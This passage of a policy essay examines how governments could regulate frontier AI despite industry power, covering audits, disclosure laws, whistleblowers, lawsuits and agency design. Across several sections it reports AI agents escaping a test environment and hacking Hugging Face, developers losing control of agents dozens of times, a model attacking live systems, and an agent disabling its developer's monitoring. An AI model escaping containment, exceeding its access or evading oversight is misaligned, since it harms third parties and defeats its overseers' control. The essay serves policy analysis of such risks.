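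Alarm can also change an administration's policy within weeks. In early June 2026 President Trump ordered voluntary reviews of frontier models. Koonin notes that Trump had withdrawn a more ambitious draft, and that the order barred officials from reading it as authority for compulsory licensing. Days later the administration used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's revenue, then more than $11 billion a quarter, did not prevent this.

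That is good evidence that the government had not lost control by June 2026, but it concerns a single company that was on poor terms with the White House. The same officials might have hesitated to act on a product from a company they liked. Emergency action also comes after a danger is visible, which is too late for irreversible harms, where Acemoglu and Lensman's case for patience is strongest.

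Developers sometimes respond to incidents on their own. Business Today reports that OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet its safety standards, after several incidents of unintended behaviour. OpenAI could make that decision without waiting for legislation, but it is also free to reverse it.

### What losing would look like

A failed bill would be weak evidence that the industry is already too powerful to regulate, since most bills fail. Stronger evidence would be the industry blocking a rule that a legislature had accepted when the companies were smaller, even though officials had good evidence of a serious harm and broad agreement on a remedy. Comparing similar proposals over time is a rough test for this. From 2024 to 2025 the comparison favoured the industry, because California replaced SB 1047 with a weaker law. It favoured regulators in 2026, when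 Illinois required the audits that California had dropped, although Anthropic's revenue had grown about fourteenfold in a year.

Dependence would be another sign that the industry had become too powerful. If officials found a dangerous fault in a widely used model but left it on the market because banks, hospitals or their own agencies could not work without it, the government would have lost control without any lobbying. It could watch for this by estimating each year how long essential services could run if a particular model suddenly became unavailable. If that time fell from months to hours, the government could not in practice enforce an order like the one against Fable 5.

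A government can also learn too slowly to regulate AI in time, even if the industry's power grows at a modest pace. In the hypothetical example with slower adoption, the government is one year too late. Cutting its learning time from four years to just under three would let it regulate in time, without slowing the companies or giving any agency new authority.

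## What would give officials and the public independent information?

If officials could learn about frontier AI without waiting for developers to tell them, they could work out which rules to write faster. Ways to get that information include outside audits, mandatory publication of safety plans, deadlines for reporting incidents, legal protection for employees who report dangers, access for researchers, and public money for those who test or study AI. Most of these already exist somewhere, often in a weak form.

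### Why it matters who pays the auditor

Officials usually cannot tell whether a developer follows its own safety plan. An auditor with access to the company's records could, but an auditor the company hires has a reason to please it. Suppose a developer pays its auditor $2 million a year and would replace it over a bad report. An auditor that hopes to keep the client for ten years then risks $20 million in fees by reporting a violation.

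The best evidence on this problem comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that 29 per cent of audits under this system falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. This happened even though auditors need a certificate, can lose it for false reports, and can audit the same plant for only three years in a row. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, much less than a proper one cost, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

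The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They chose about half at random for a new system:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings.
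4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from choosing more honest auditors. About six months after the last audits, average emissions from plants in the new system were also 0.21 standard deviations lower than those from the other plants, and the dirtiest plants had made the largest cuts.

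The four changes came as a package, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Central payment alone might have failed, since a plant could still have bribed an auditor whose readings nobody checked. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

AI audits so far look more like Gujarat's old system. National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reports that from 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor with relevant expertise and no financial conflicts of interest, and to publish a redacted report. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and summaries of the law mention no repeat checks or rewards for accuracy. Voluntary assessments are weaker still. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of these assessments.

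A state could copy the experiment by charging developers a fee and assigning the auditors itself. Repeat checks would be harder than they are for pollution readings, because judgements about an AI model's safety often have no right answer. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that the Illinois law would have auditors make "highly subjective determinations", as WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports. That description fits deciding whether precautions are good enough, but not checking whether a company ran the tests it promised, which a second auditor could confirm from the same records.

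Developers could also weaken audits by writing the standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body for frontier AI by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Auditors badly need clearer standards, but a body the developers control might choose tests they already pass.

### Safety plans that outsiders can read

Compulsory publication gives outsiders more basic information, namely what precautions a company has promised to take. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls it the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, says the idea is for companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, for the government to check their claims,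 and for legislators to use what they learn to write better laws.

Companies disclose much less when nobody requires them to. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions, such as how much computing power they used and who tested a model before release. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024.

| Frontier developer | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 |
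|---|---|
| Meta | −29 |
| OpenAI | −14 |
| Google | −6 |
| Anthropic | −5 |
| xAI | Not scored in 2024; 14 out of 100 in 2025 |

The fall probably overstates how much more secretive companies became, because the researchers changed many of the questions and added several companies. But some companies did stop disclosing facts they had published before. IBM scored 95, so a company can be this open, at least if it isn't competing to build the most capable models. The index came out just before SB 53 took effect, so it is a useful baseline for judging the law.

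Publishing a plan also means little if the company can quietly change it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026) compared successive versions of developers' safety frameworks with the companies' explanations of what had changed. The companies clearly identified 36% of material changes, referred to 34% only vaguely, and left out 30%. Three-quarters of the changes Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment, and companies were less likely to announce a weakening clearly than a strengthening. xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions.

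These figures call for some caution because a Claude model did the first round of coding, no second person coded the documents independently, and a simple count gives a trivial change the same weight as a vital one. Still, Zhu's proposed remedy would take little effort. California requires developers to justify a material change within 30 days, but not to list every commitment they altered. Anthropic already publishes copies of its main policy with each change to the text marked.

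The first serious dispute about compliance with SB 53 concerns OpenAI. The law lets a company write its own framework but requires the company to follow it. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework promising to rate each new model from one to three on four kinds of risk, including loss of control. Forlini and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, report that OpenAI gave no such ratings for its next three major releases. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI broke the law at least three times. OpenAI says it is confident that it complied. It tested the models under a different framework, but the Midas Project says that framework does not assess loss of control.

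If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI got into trouble under the law because it had promised something specific. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise other developers to promise less. Legislators could prevent this by specifying which risks every framework must rate.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Incident reports should tell officials about failures that would otherwise stay inside a company. It is too early to judge California's system. In early 2026 the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, was still using contact details on its website instead of an official reporting system, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the office's first annual summary is not due until January 2027. The summary will combine and anonymise the reports, so readers may not learn which company had which failure.

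Public incident databases are a poor substitute because their totals depend heavily on what each one counts. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before, while an OECD monitor has recently averaged more than 300 a month, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026).

If a reporting deadline starts only when a company discovers an incident, the company can avoid it by not looking for incidents. California's 15-day deadline starts at discovery, and Mondaq lists "discover" among the terms the law leaves undefined. If the law covered breaches like the Australian Medicare one, such a deadline would have brought OpenAI's report forward by two weeks, but the company had already taken almost eight weeks to notice the breach.

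OpenAI has since proposed a partial solution. It wants California to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Failing to monitor would then be a violation in itself. However, OpenAI's definition of a serious incident covers only conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, so it would exclude an agent that switched off OpenAI's own monitoring.

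AI developers might report more near misses under a rule like the one used in aviation. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots and others, and the Federal Aviation Administration usually waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. A similar rule for AI should not protect a company that ignored repeated warnings.

### Protection for employees who report dangers

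An employee may already know about a problem that an auditor can miss because nobody mentions it. But the free-rider problem is severe, since everybody benefits from a warning while the person who gives it risks their career. This may be why none of the FAA's representatives at Boeing who knew about the alarming simulator test appears to have reported it.

SB 53 bans retaliation against "covered employees" who report a serious danger to the public or a violation of the law. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that these are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group. A product engineer who happens to see a falsified safety test may therefore have to rely on California's general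 whistleblower law.

The protection is substantial for those it covers. Large developers must provide an anonymous way to report concerns. If an employee shows that retaliation probably contributed to a decision, the company must prove that it had legitimate, independent reasons for it.

Research on corporate fraud suggests that rewarding whistleblowers helps too. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the cases in health care, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, but only 14 per cent in other industries. Health care may differ in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

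A reward based on SB 53's fines would be small. Thirty per cent of the maximum fine for one violation is $300,000, and an early employee of OpenAI or Anthropic may own shares worth many times that. The shares also give companies a way to discourage criticism. Until 2024 OpenAI had departing employees sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares if they disparaged the company, and it dropped the practice only after a journalist revealed it.

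### Access for outside researchers

Independent researchers might find dangers that neither the developer nor its auditor thought to look for. A developer can refuse them access or close their accounts for trying to get around a model's safeguards. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers who do this in good faith and report what they find. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended one, but SB 53 does not include one.

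Wan and colleagues found that companies publish many evaluations but rarely enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and that only some developers let outsiders test a model before release. Outsiders know even less about models that companies use only internally. Under SB 53, large developers send the state a confidential quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) suggest that such reports should cover what the models can do, how the company uses them, what safeguards apply and who is in charge.

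The EU's experience with social media shows that a right of access to data needs enforcement. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to share data with researchers. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

An AI developer could obstruct researchers by approving only friendly ones or by delaying access until the model was obsolete. It could also insist on a veto over publication, as Anthropic did for METR's first review. A public body that chose the researchers and set the terms could prevent much of this, though it would still depend on the developer to supply the right version of the model.

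### Public money for evaluators and academics

Researchers who need a company's money or computing power are not fully independent of it. Governments can reduce this dependence by funding their own testing institutes, research grants and public computing. SB 53 set up a consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster, but the consortium's proposal to the legislature is not due until January 2027, according to ZwillGen.

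Publicly funded evaluation would have a modest cost compared with the industry's income. A 0.1 per cent charge on OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue would raise more than $100 million a year if revenue continued at its level in the third quarter of 2026. The British AI Security Institute discovered that Claude Mythos 5 would attack live systems, which suggests that a publicly funded evaluator can produce information worth paying for.

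Companies can defeat the purpose of public funding by hiring the people it supports. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Dean Ball, who contributed to *Trust but Verify*, have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI respectively. Kevin Klyman, who worked on the Transparency Index, took a role at Google after the team had finalised its scores. One contributor to the Carnegie report instead joined the California office that receives incident reports. Nothing suggests that the company jobs affected the work, but researchers who hope to work for a developer have a reason to criticise it less. Higher public salaries would help, though no government is likely to match what the developers pay.

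Lobbyists can also try to get an institute's budget cut. Funding the institute with a charge on the industry's revenue would make this harder, but would give the institute a reason to want the industry to grow.

### Trade secrets, security and scarce auditors

Developers object that disclosure would give their methods to competitors. The usual reply is to show sensitive details only to officials or auditors and publish the rest. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security information, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years, according to Glassman in *California's SB 53*. Companies still decide what is sensitive, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's second review. An official or independent reviewer with access to the full text should be able to overrule a redaction.

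The security objection is stronger, because a detailed account of how a company's monitoring failed could help criminals, or even an AI model, evade it. Software researchers often handle this by telling the company first and publishing once it has had time to fix the flaw, and the same practice would suit many AI incidents. Confidential reports to the government also carry some risk, because a small state office that holds every developer's secrets is an attractive target for hackers.

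Disclosure is useful even when companies' frameworks are vague, since Zhu could still use them to show that companies were weakening their commitments. But xAI's cursory framework supports another complaint, that disclosure laws produce paperwork that reveals nothing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that developers' frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk, so auditors often have no stated limit to check a company against. These weaknesses are a good reason to require specific answers and to check them.

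Finally, there may be too few qualified auditors who do not depend on the developers. In Gujarat, more audit firms wanted to join the new system than it needed, probably because the fee now covered the cost of the work. Finding auditors for frontier AI is harder, because a good auditor has to understand systems that only a few thousand people know how to build. Illinois has allowed some time by starting its audits in 2028. AI can also help. Wan and colleagues used AI agents to search for company disclosures, although people still had to review what the agents found. But an auditor that relied on Claude to examine Anthropic would depend on the company in a new way.

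### Who would use the information?

Hardly any voters will read a published risk report, so the information helps only if some smaller group has the skill to interpret it and a reason to act on it.

The Gujarat experiment illustrates this. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the legal limit, and those plants cut their pollution the most once the auditors became reliable. Before the experiment, the regulator had thought the reports so inaccurate that it reviewed them mostly as a formality. Accurate reports would probably have changed little if the regulator had kept ignoring them.

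Large customers may use information about AI. In the Transparency Index, companies that sell mainly to businesses scored considerably higher than those that sell to consumers, perhaps because business customers such as banks have lawyers who ask questions that consumers don't. But a bank cares mostly about risks to itself. It may want to know whether a model leaks customer data but have little interest in whether the model could help somebody build a weapon.

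Watchdog groups care about the wider risks and can make them easier to understand. The Midas Project found OpenAI's missing ratings by comparing what the company had promised with what it published. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies' safety practices. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that no company got better than a C+. But these groups have little power to enforce the rules. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, only the attorney general can sue a developer for violating SB 53's disclosure and reporting duties.

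California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has shown that he is willing to sue a large developer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. He did so even though the state benefits greatly from the AI industry. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that AI investment, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

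Even Bonta says he has struggled to get information from OpenAI. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes his complaint that the company answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. His office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about these incidents. OpenAI replies that it has published technical and independent reports and will keep sharing information with his office, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations yet. If the case goes ahead, a judge could order OpenAI to produce records that it has not disclosed under SB 53 or in response to the subpoenas.

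## What would limit the industry's power over the rules?

An official who learns that a model is dangerous may still lack the authority to act, or may want a job at the company that built it, and better information solves neither problem. A good remedy would make it harder for companies to weaken rules, but no easier for them to shut out competitors. It also should not give the government a way to punish companies it dislikes, a danger that became real in 2026.

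### An agency created early

Callander proposes that legislators hand AI regulation to an independent agency before the industry reaches full strength. Most bills need 60 votes in the US Senate, so a strict law is hard to pass but also hard to repeal. Until Congress acts, the companies need only 41 senators to block a rule. Once an agency can write the rule itself, the companies need 60 senators, a majority of the House and usually the president to take that power away.

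Callander asks how different finance might look if Congress had created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before the lending abuses of the 2000s instead of after them. But creating an agency offers limited protection, because later governments can weaken it. In 2025 the Trump administration told the bureau's staff to stop most of their work, and Congress cut the bureau's maximum funding by almost half in a budget bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate.

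A more modest option is to assign AI in advance to an existing agency. When several agencies could claim a subject, companies and activists "venue shop", taking their issues to the agency most sympathetic to them. The choice of agency also determines whether lawyers, economists or engineers will make the rules.

An agency set up early protects better against weak rules than against barriers to entry. The protected industries Stigler described often had regulators, and an agency that licenses AI models could refuse licenses to newcomers. Legislators could reduce this risk by limiting the agency to catastrophic dangers. That limit would also answer part of Ball's objection that every threatened profession would lobby a central regulator.

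### Keeping money, jobs and sympathy apart

Callander also proposes stopping any one firm from collecting all the ingredients of political power. The firms with the most money would be separate from those with many employees or a message the public likes. For example, a government might bar a frontier developer from buying a company that makes hospital software, so that the developer could not present a rule on model testing as a threat to patients whose hospitals use its software.

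Wealth and large workforces are already partly separate, since OpenAI and Anthropic are rich but employ few people. But Amazon has both and owns part of Anthropic, so a serious policy of keeping them in separate companies would have to cover shareholdings as well as mergers.

Separate firms can still lobby together, as the White House accord showed, so separation would do little to stop companies from weakening a rule that raises costs for all of them. It might do more to prevent barriers to entry, because a developer that cannot own the applications built on its models has less reason to want rules that hurt rival applications.

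Callander thinks legislators should also consider the industry's divisions when they decide whether to regulate models or the applications built on them. If duties fall only on developers, the hospitals and shops that use AI have little reason to join developers in opposing them. Colorado's AI Act drew complaints from businesses that use AI and never took effect in its original form. California's SB 53, which falls mainly on a few large developers, is in force. The comparison is rough because SB 53 also requires much less.

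### Officials, lobbyists and public advocates

In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) recommends cooling-off periods before officials can join AI developers, disclosure of private meetings, and enough technical staff for regulators to check companies' claims themselves. In Laffont and Tirole's model, a cooling-off period reduces the value of the job a firm can promise an official in return for silence. If the job pays $500,000 a year more than the government does, a two-year wait costs the official $1 million. But an honest specialist would lose the same amount, so fewer specialists would take the government job. A shorter ban that covers only the companies an official personally oversaw might work better.

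If lobbyists had to state in their federal filings what change they wanted, outsiders could compare a company's private requests with its public ones. The filings would show requests for exemptions as well as for burdens on rivals, so this reform would work against both forms of capture. It would also supply some of the evidence of intent that Carpenter and Moss require. Executives could still avoid disclosure by making their requests in informal conversations, unless officials had to record those too.

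The law could also require political nonprofits to name their donors. Voters would then know who paid for an advertisement, but a vindictive administration could use the same information to punish donors.

Unlike these measures, a publicly funded office could represent the public directly whenever a government writes rules for AI. In most American states, a similar office already argues for consumers when an electricity company asks to raise its prices. This would directly address free-riding, because taxes would pay for work that no individual would fund. A budget of $10 million a year would cost each American adult about four cents.

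Such an advocate could oppose both loopholes and rules that raise prices by excluding competitors. But an office that represents consumers might care more about cheap chatbots than about catastrophic risk, which threatens people whether or not they use AI. Its legal mandate would therefore have to cover people who don't use AI. The legislature could also cut the office's budget if the office angered someone powerful.

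### Floors, ceilings and many regulators

If federal law sets a ceiling on state rules, the companies can weaken the rules for the whole country by winning once in Congress. With a federal floor, they also have to win in every state that might go further. If they had an 80 per cent chance of defeating a strict bill in each of ten states, and the results were independent, they would have only an 11 per cent chance of defeating all ten. In practice the results are linked, since the same companies lobby everywhere and New York weakened its law to match California's.

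A federal floor therefore protects strongly against corrosive capture, but it does less to prevent barriers to entry, because a state could still pass a rule that only rich firms can afford to follow. Congress would also have to decide who judges whether a state law is stricter than the federal one, a question that Broadband Breakfast raises about Lori Trahan's proposal. A state law might require more frequent audits but exempt more companies, and a court could reasonably call it either stricter or weaker.

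Even the ceiling in the original FRONTIER Act would leave states some power, because it would exempt general laws, protections for minors and the states' own purchasing rules. California could perhaps still refuse to buy models from a developer that had not passed a thorough audit.

Having many regulators spreads the risk of capture, but it can also let companies choose the most lenient one. How much choice they have depends on the law's reach. A developer may be able to choose which federal agency to approach, but it cannot avoid a state's law by moving its office out of the state if the law covers everyone who sells in that state.

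### Regulators that compete for clients

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, would let companies choose their regulator on purpose. Gillian Hadfield is a scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which the scheme would regulate. They argue that legislatures lack the technical skill to write detailed AI rules, while industry bodies lack the democratic authority. Governments would therefore set the outcomes, and licensed private regulators would compete to find ways of reaching them. Their example is the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon:

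1. The government sets a date by which every frontier developer must hire a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks models to find their weaknesses.
2. An expert group licenses companies whose tests give high confidence that a model would not help terrorists produce certain toxins.
3. Each developer chooses a licensed company, pays it, and may switch to another.
4. The government keeps checking the companies' work, and can suspend or revoke their licences.

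The private regulators are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency but not on leniency, because all of them must achieve the outcome the government sets. Hadfield and Clark hope the prospect of profit will draw engineers and investors into building better tests.

The obvious risk of capture in this system is that a regulator would go easy on a client to keep its business. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this, and cite the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crisis, which had legal protection from liability and no formal government supervision. They think supervision would be easier in their scheme, since a government might oversee five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. But only about five companies train frontier models. With five regulators, each would have one client on average, and would have no business left if that client switched. Regulators that also served smaller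 developers or worked in several countries would be less dependent on any one client.

Outcomes are also hard to measure when the harm is rare. Suppose careful testing leaves a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI disaster each year and careless testing leaves 1 per cent. After ten years, a careless regulator would still have a 90 per cent chance of a clean record. The government would have to attack some of the approved models itself to find out which regulators were careless. Hadfield and Clark want developers to keep the power to choose their regulators, but auditors in Gujarat became more honest under a system that took that power away from the plants they audited.

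Private regulators would become an interest group too. They would profit from more compulsory testing, whether or not it made anyone safer, and from licensing terms that kept out new regulators.

Ball, who drew on Hadfield and Clark's work and has since joined OpenAI, proposes a voluntary scheme in which a government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit each participating developer once a year. People could not sue a certified developer for injuries or losses caused by someone else's misuse of its model unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

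Ball relies on collective punishment to stop developers from choosing the most lenient body. If the commission revokes a body's licence, every developer it certified loses protection, so a careful developer has a reason to avoid a body that is lenient with its rivals. But if four of the five frontier developers used the same body, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once. The commission might hesitate to do that, much as governments hesitate to let a large bank fail.

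Voluntary participation also limits how strict the standards can be. A developer that expects lawsuits over misuse to cost $50 million a year will refuse standards that cost it more than that, unless customers also value the certificate. The companies could therefore weaken the standards without lobbying the commission, by persuading legislators or judges to make lawsuits harder to win.

Ball's plan could also favour established firms. A start-up that could not afford certification would still face lawsuits that its certified rivals were protected from. Ball suggests that some private bodies might specialise in start-ups or open models, which would help if their standards were cheaper to meet.

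### What lawsuits can add

Courts are a useful check because companies cannot lobby a judge as they lobby a legislator, and a judge can order a company to hand over its records. Ball objects to relying on courts, arguing that nobody sues a telephone company when criminals use its lines for fraud, that only about half of the money awarded in injury cases reaches the victims, and that juries with no knowledge of AI would end up writing the first safety standards.

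These are good objections to blaming a developer for what its customers do, but they are much weaker against California's suit over the July attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack during an OpenAI test. Ball would still hold a developer liable if its model escaped and harmed others.

The state's two main claims are that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing, in breach of California's Unfair Competition Law, and that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community at large. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted each of the 80 or so incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe about $200,000, which is roughly what OpenAI takes in as revenue every two minutes.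 The court could count many more violations, for example by treating each misleading statement separately.

The suit's other demands could matter far more. California wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the suit would also force the company to monitor its models and test them securely, so a judge could impose something close to a safety rule that no legislature has passed.

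OpenAI says the state has singled it out for a problem that every major developer has found. The figure of 80 incidents came from OpenAI itself. If the company that reports its failures is the one that gets sued, others may look less carefully for theirs. A court could reduce this risk by treating prompt disclosure as a reason for a smaller penalty.

The industry would find it hard to capture every state at once. The Associated Press reported that at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT. Florida's Republican attorney general and California's Democratic one have both sued, so the cases are not simply a partisan attack. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a joint letter telling the company to preserve its records and stop the tests that led to a breach until it could show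 they were safe.

Lawsuits usually come after the harm, and no company could pay for the damage from a catastrophe. Relying on lawsuits would mean less paperwork for newcomers than requiring a licence, but a claim small enough for Google to pay easily could bankrupt a start-up.

### When the government is the danger

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how a government can use its existing powers against a company. In July 2025 Anthropic won a defence contract worth up to $200 million. The contract barred the military from using Anthropic's Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

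On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, or he would declare it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military.

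Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, because the government had relied on two laws.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | Sabotage or subversion by "an adversary" | Any person who may "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Was Anthropic a risk under it? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
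| Free speech | The government retaliated unlawfully | No violation |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation stands |

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government's only justification for its three actions against Anthropic was a four-page memorandum dated after two of them. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people cannot fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance".

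The appeals court interpreted the broader statute before it differently. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulating the product, whatever the company's motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

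The government has a serious argument for refusing to buy Claude, but that argument does not explain why a contractor should have to stop using Claude for work unrelated to the military. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, says Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. An army can reasonably refuse to buy a product that might not work when needed. Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, and declining to buy Claude would have met this concern.

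Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October, and the designation remains in force for Pentagon work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) states that the government "only had to win once". A government with several overlapping powers can choose the most convenient law, just as a company can seek out the friendliest agency.

The government wanted fewer restrictions on Claude, so the dispute was not about making AI safer. It still affects the politics of safety, because Anthropic pays for much of the campaign for stricter rules and other companies have now seen that criticising the administration can hurt a company. The industry's usual lobbyists saw the danger too. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from TechNet, CCIA and employees of OpenAI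 and Google.

Mehta would guard against such abuse by limiting what regulators may do with the information they collect, giving companies access to the courts, and making the regulators' powers expire unless the legislature renews them. Court review is essential but slow. The appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case, so Anthropic waited more than six months for a ruling with the designation still in force. A smaller company might not have survived that long.

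Expiry dates would undo the advantage of creating an agency early, because the industry would again need only 41 senators, this time to block renewal of the agency's powers. A better safeguard is to define in advance what conduct justifies an order, apply the same standard to every developer, and let emergency orders last only days without a hearing. This would make it harder to use an order to punish a critic, and legislators would not have to renew the agency's powers every few years.

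### What can pass while the industry is strong

The easiest remedies use existing law or need only the failure of a bill.

| Remedy | Who has to act | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits under existing law | State attorneys general | Already under way |
| Keeping stricter state laws | Nobody, unless Congress passes a ceiling | Good |
| More power for an existing agency | A state legislature or Congress | Good in some states |
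| Licensed private regulators | A state legislature or Congress | Fair |
| Cooling-off periods and meeting records | Legislatures, or agencies for their own staff | Fair |
| A public advocate for AI | A state legislature or Congress | Fair in states, poor in Congress |
| A new federal AI agency | Congress | Poor |
| Naming nonprofits' donors | Congress | Poor |
| Separating business functions | Congress, or courts under antitrust law | Poor |

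California legislators cut the proposed new agency from SB 1047, while New York let its existing Department of Financial Services write some AI rules. Legislators may find it easier to give a duty to an office that already has a building and a budget, and they can add more duties later.

Licensed private regulators have a fair chance of being adopted because the FRONTIER Act already includes a version of them for the largest developers. Ball's plan would probably meet the least resistance from the companies, since it protects them from lawsuits. That protection is also a reason for legislators to be careful. If they grant something so valuable first and the certificates turn out to be worthless, they will have to take it away from a richer industry.

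Donor disclosure and cooling-off rules have a different problem, because they restrict the people who would vote on them. Bills to make political nonprofits name their donors have repeatedly failed in Congress since 2010. Some of the world's most valuable companies would fight separation hardest, because it would threaten them directly. Blocking future mergers is more realistic than breaking up existing firms.

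It is easier to argue for a federal floor than to pass one. Without any federal law, states can already regulate as strictly as they like, so supporters of state laws need only block a federal ceiling. Companies want a national law mainly to escape state laws, which a floor would leave in place. Congress could still offer companies something smaller, such as a single incident report that every state accepts, in return for accepting an agency with real powers.
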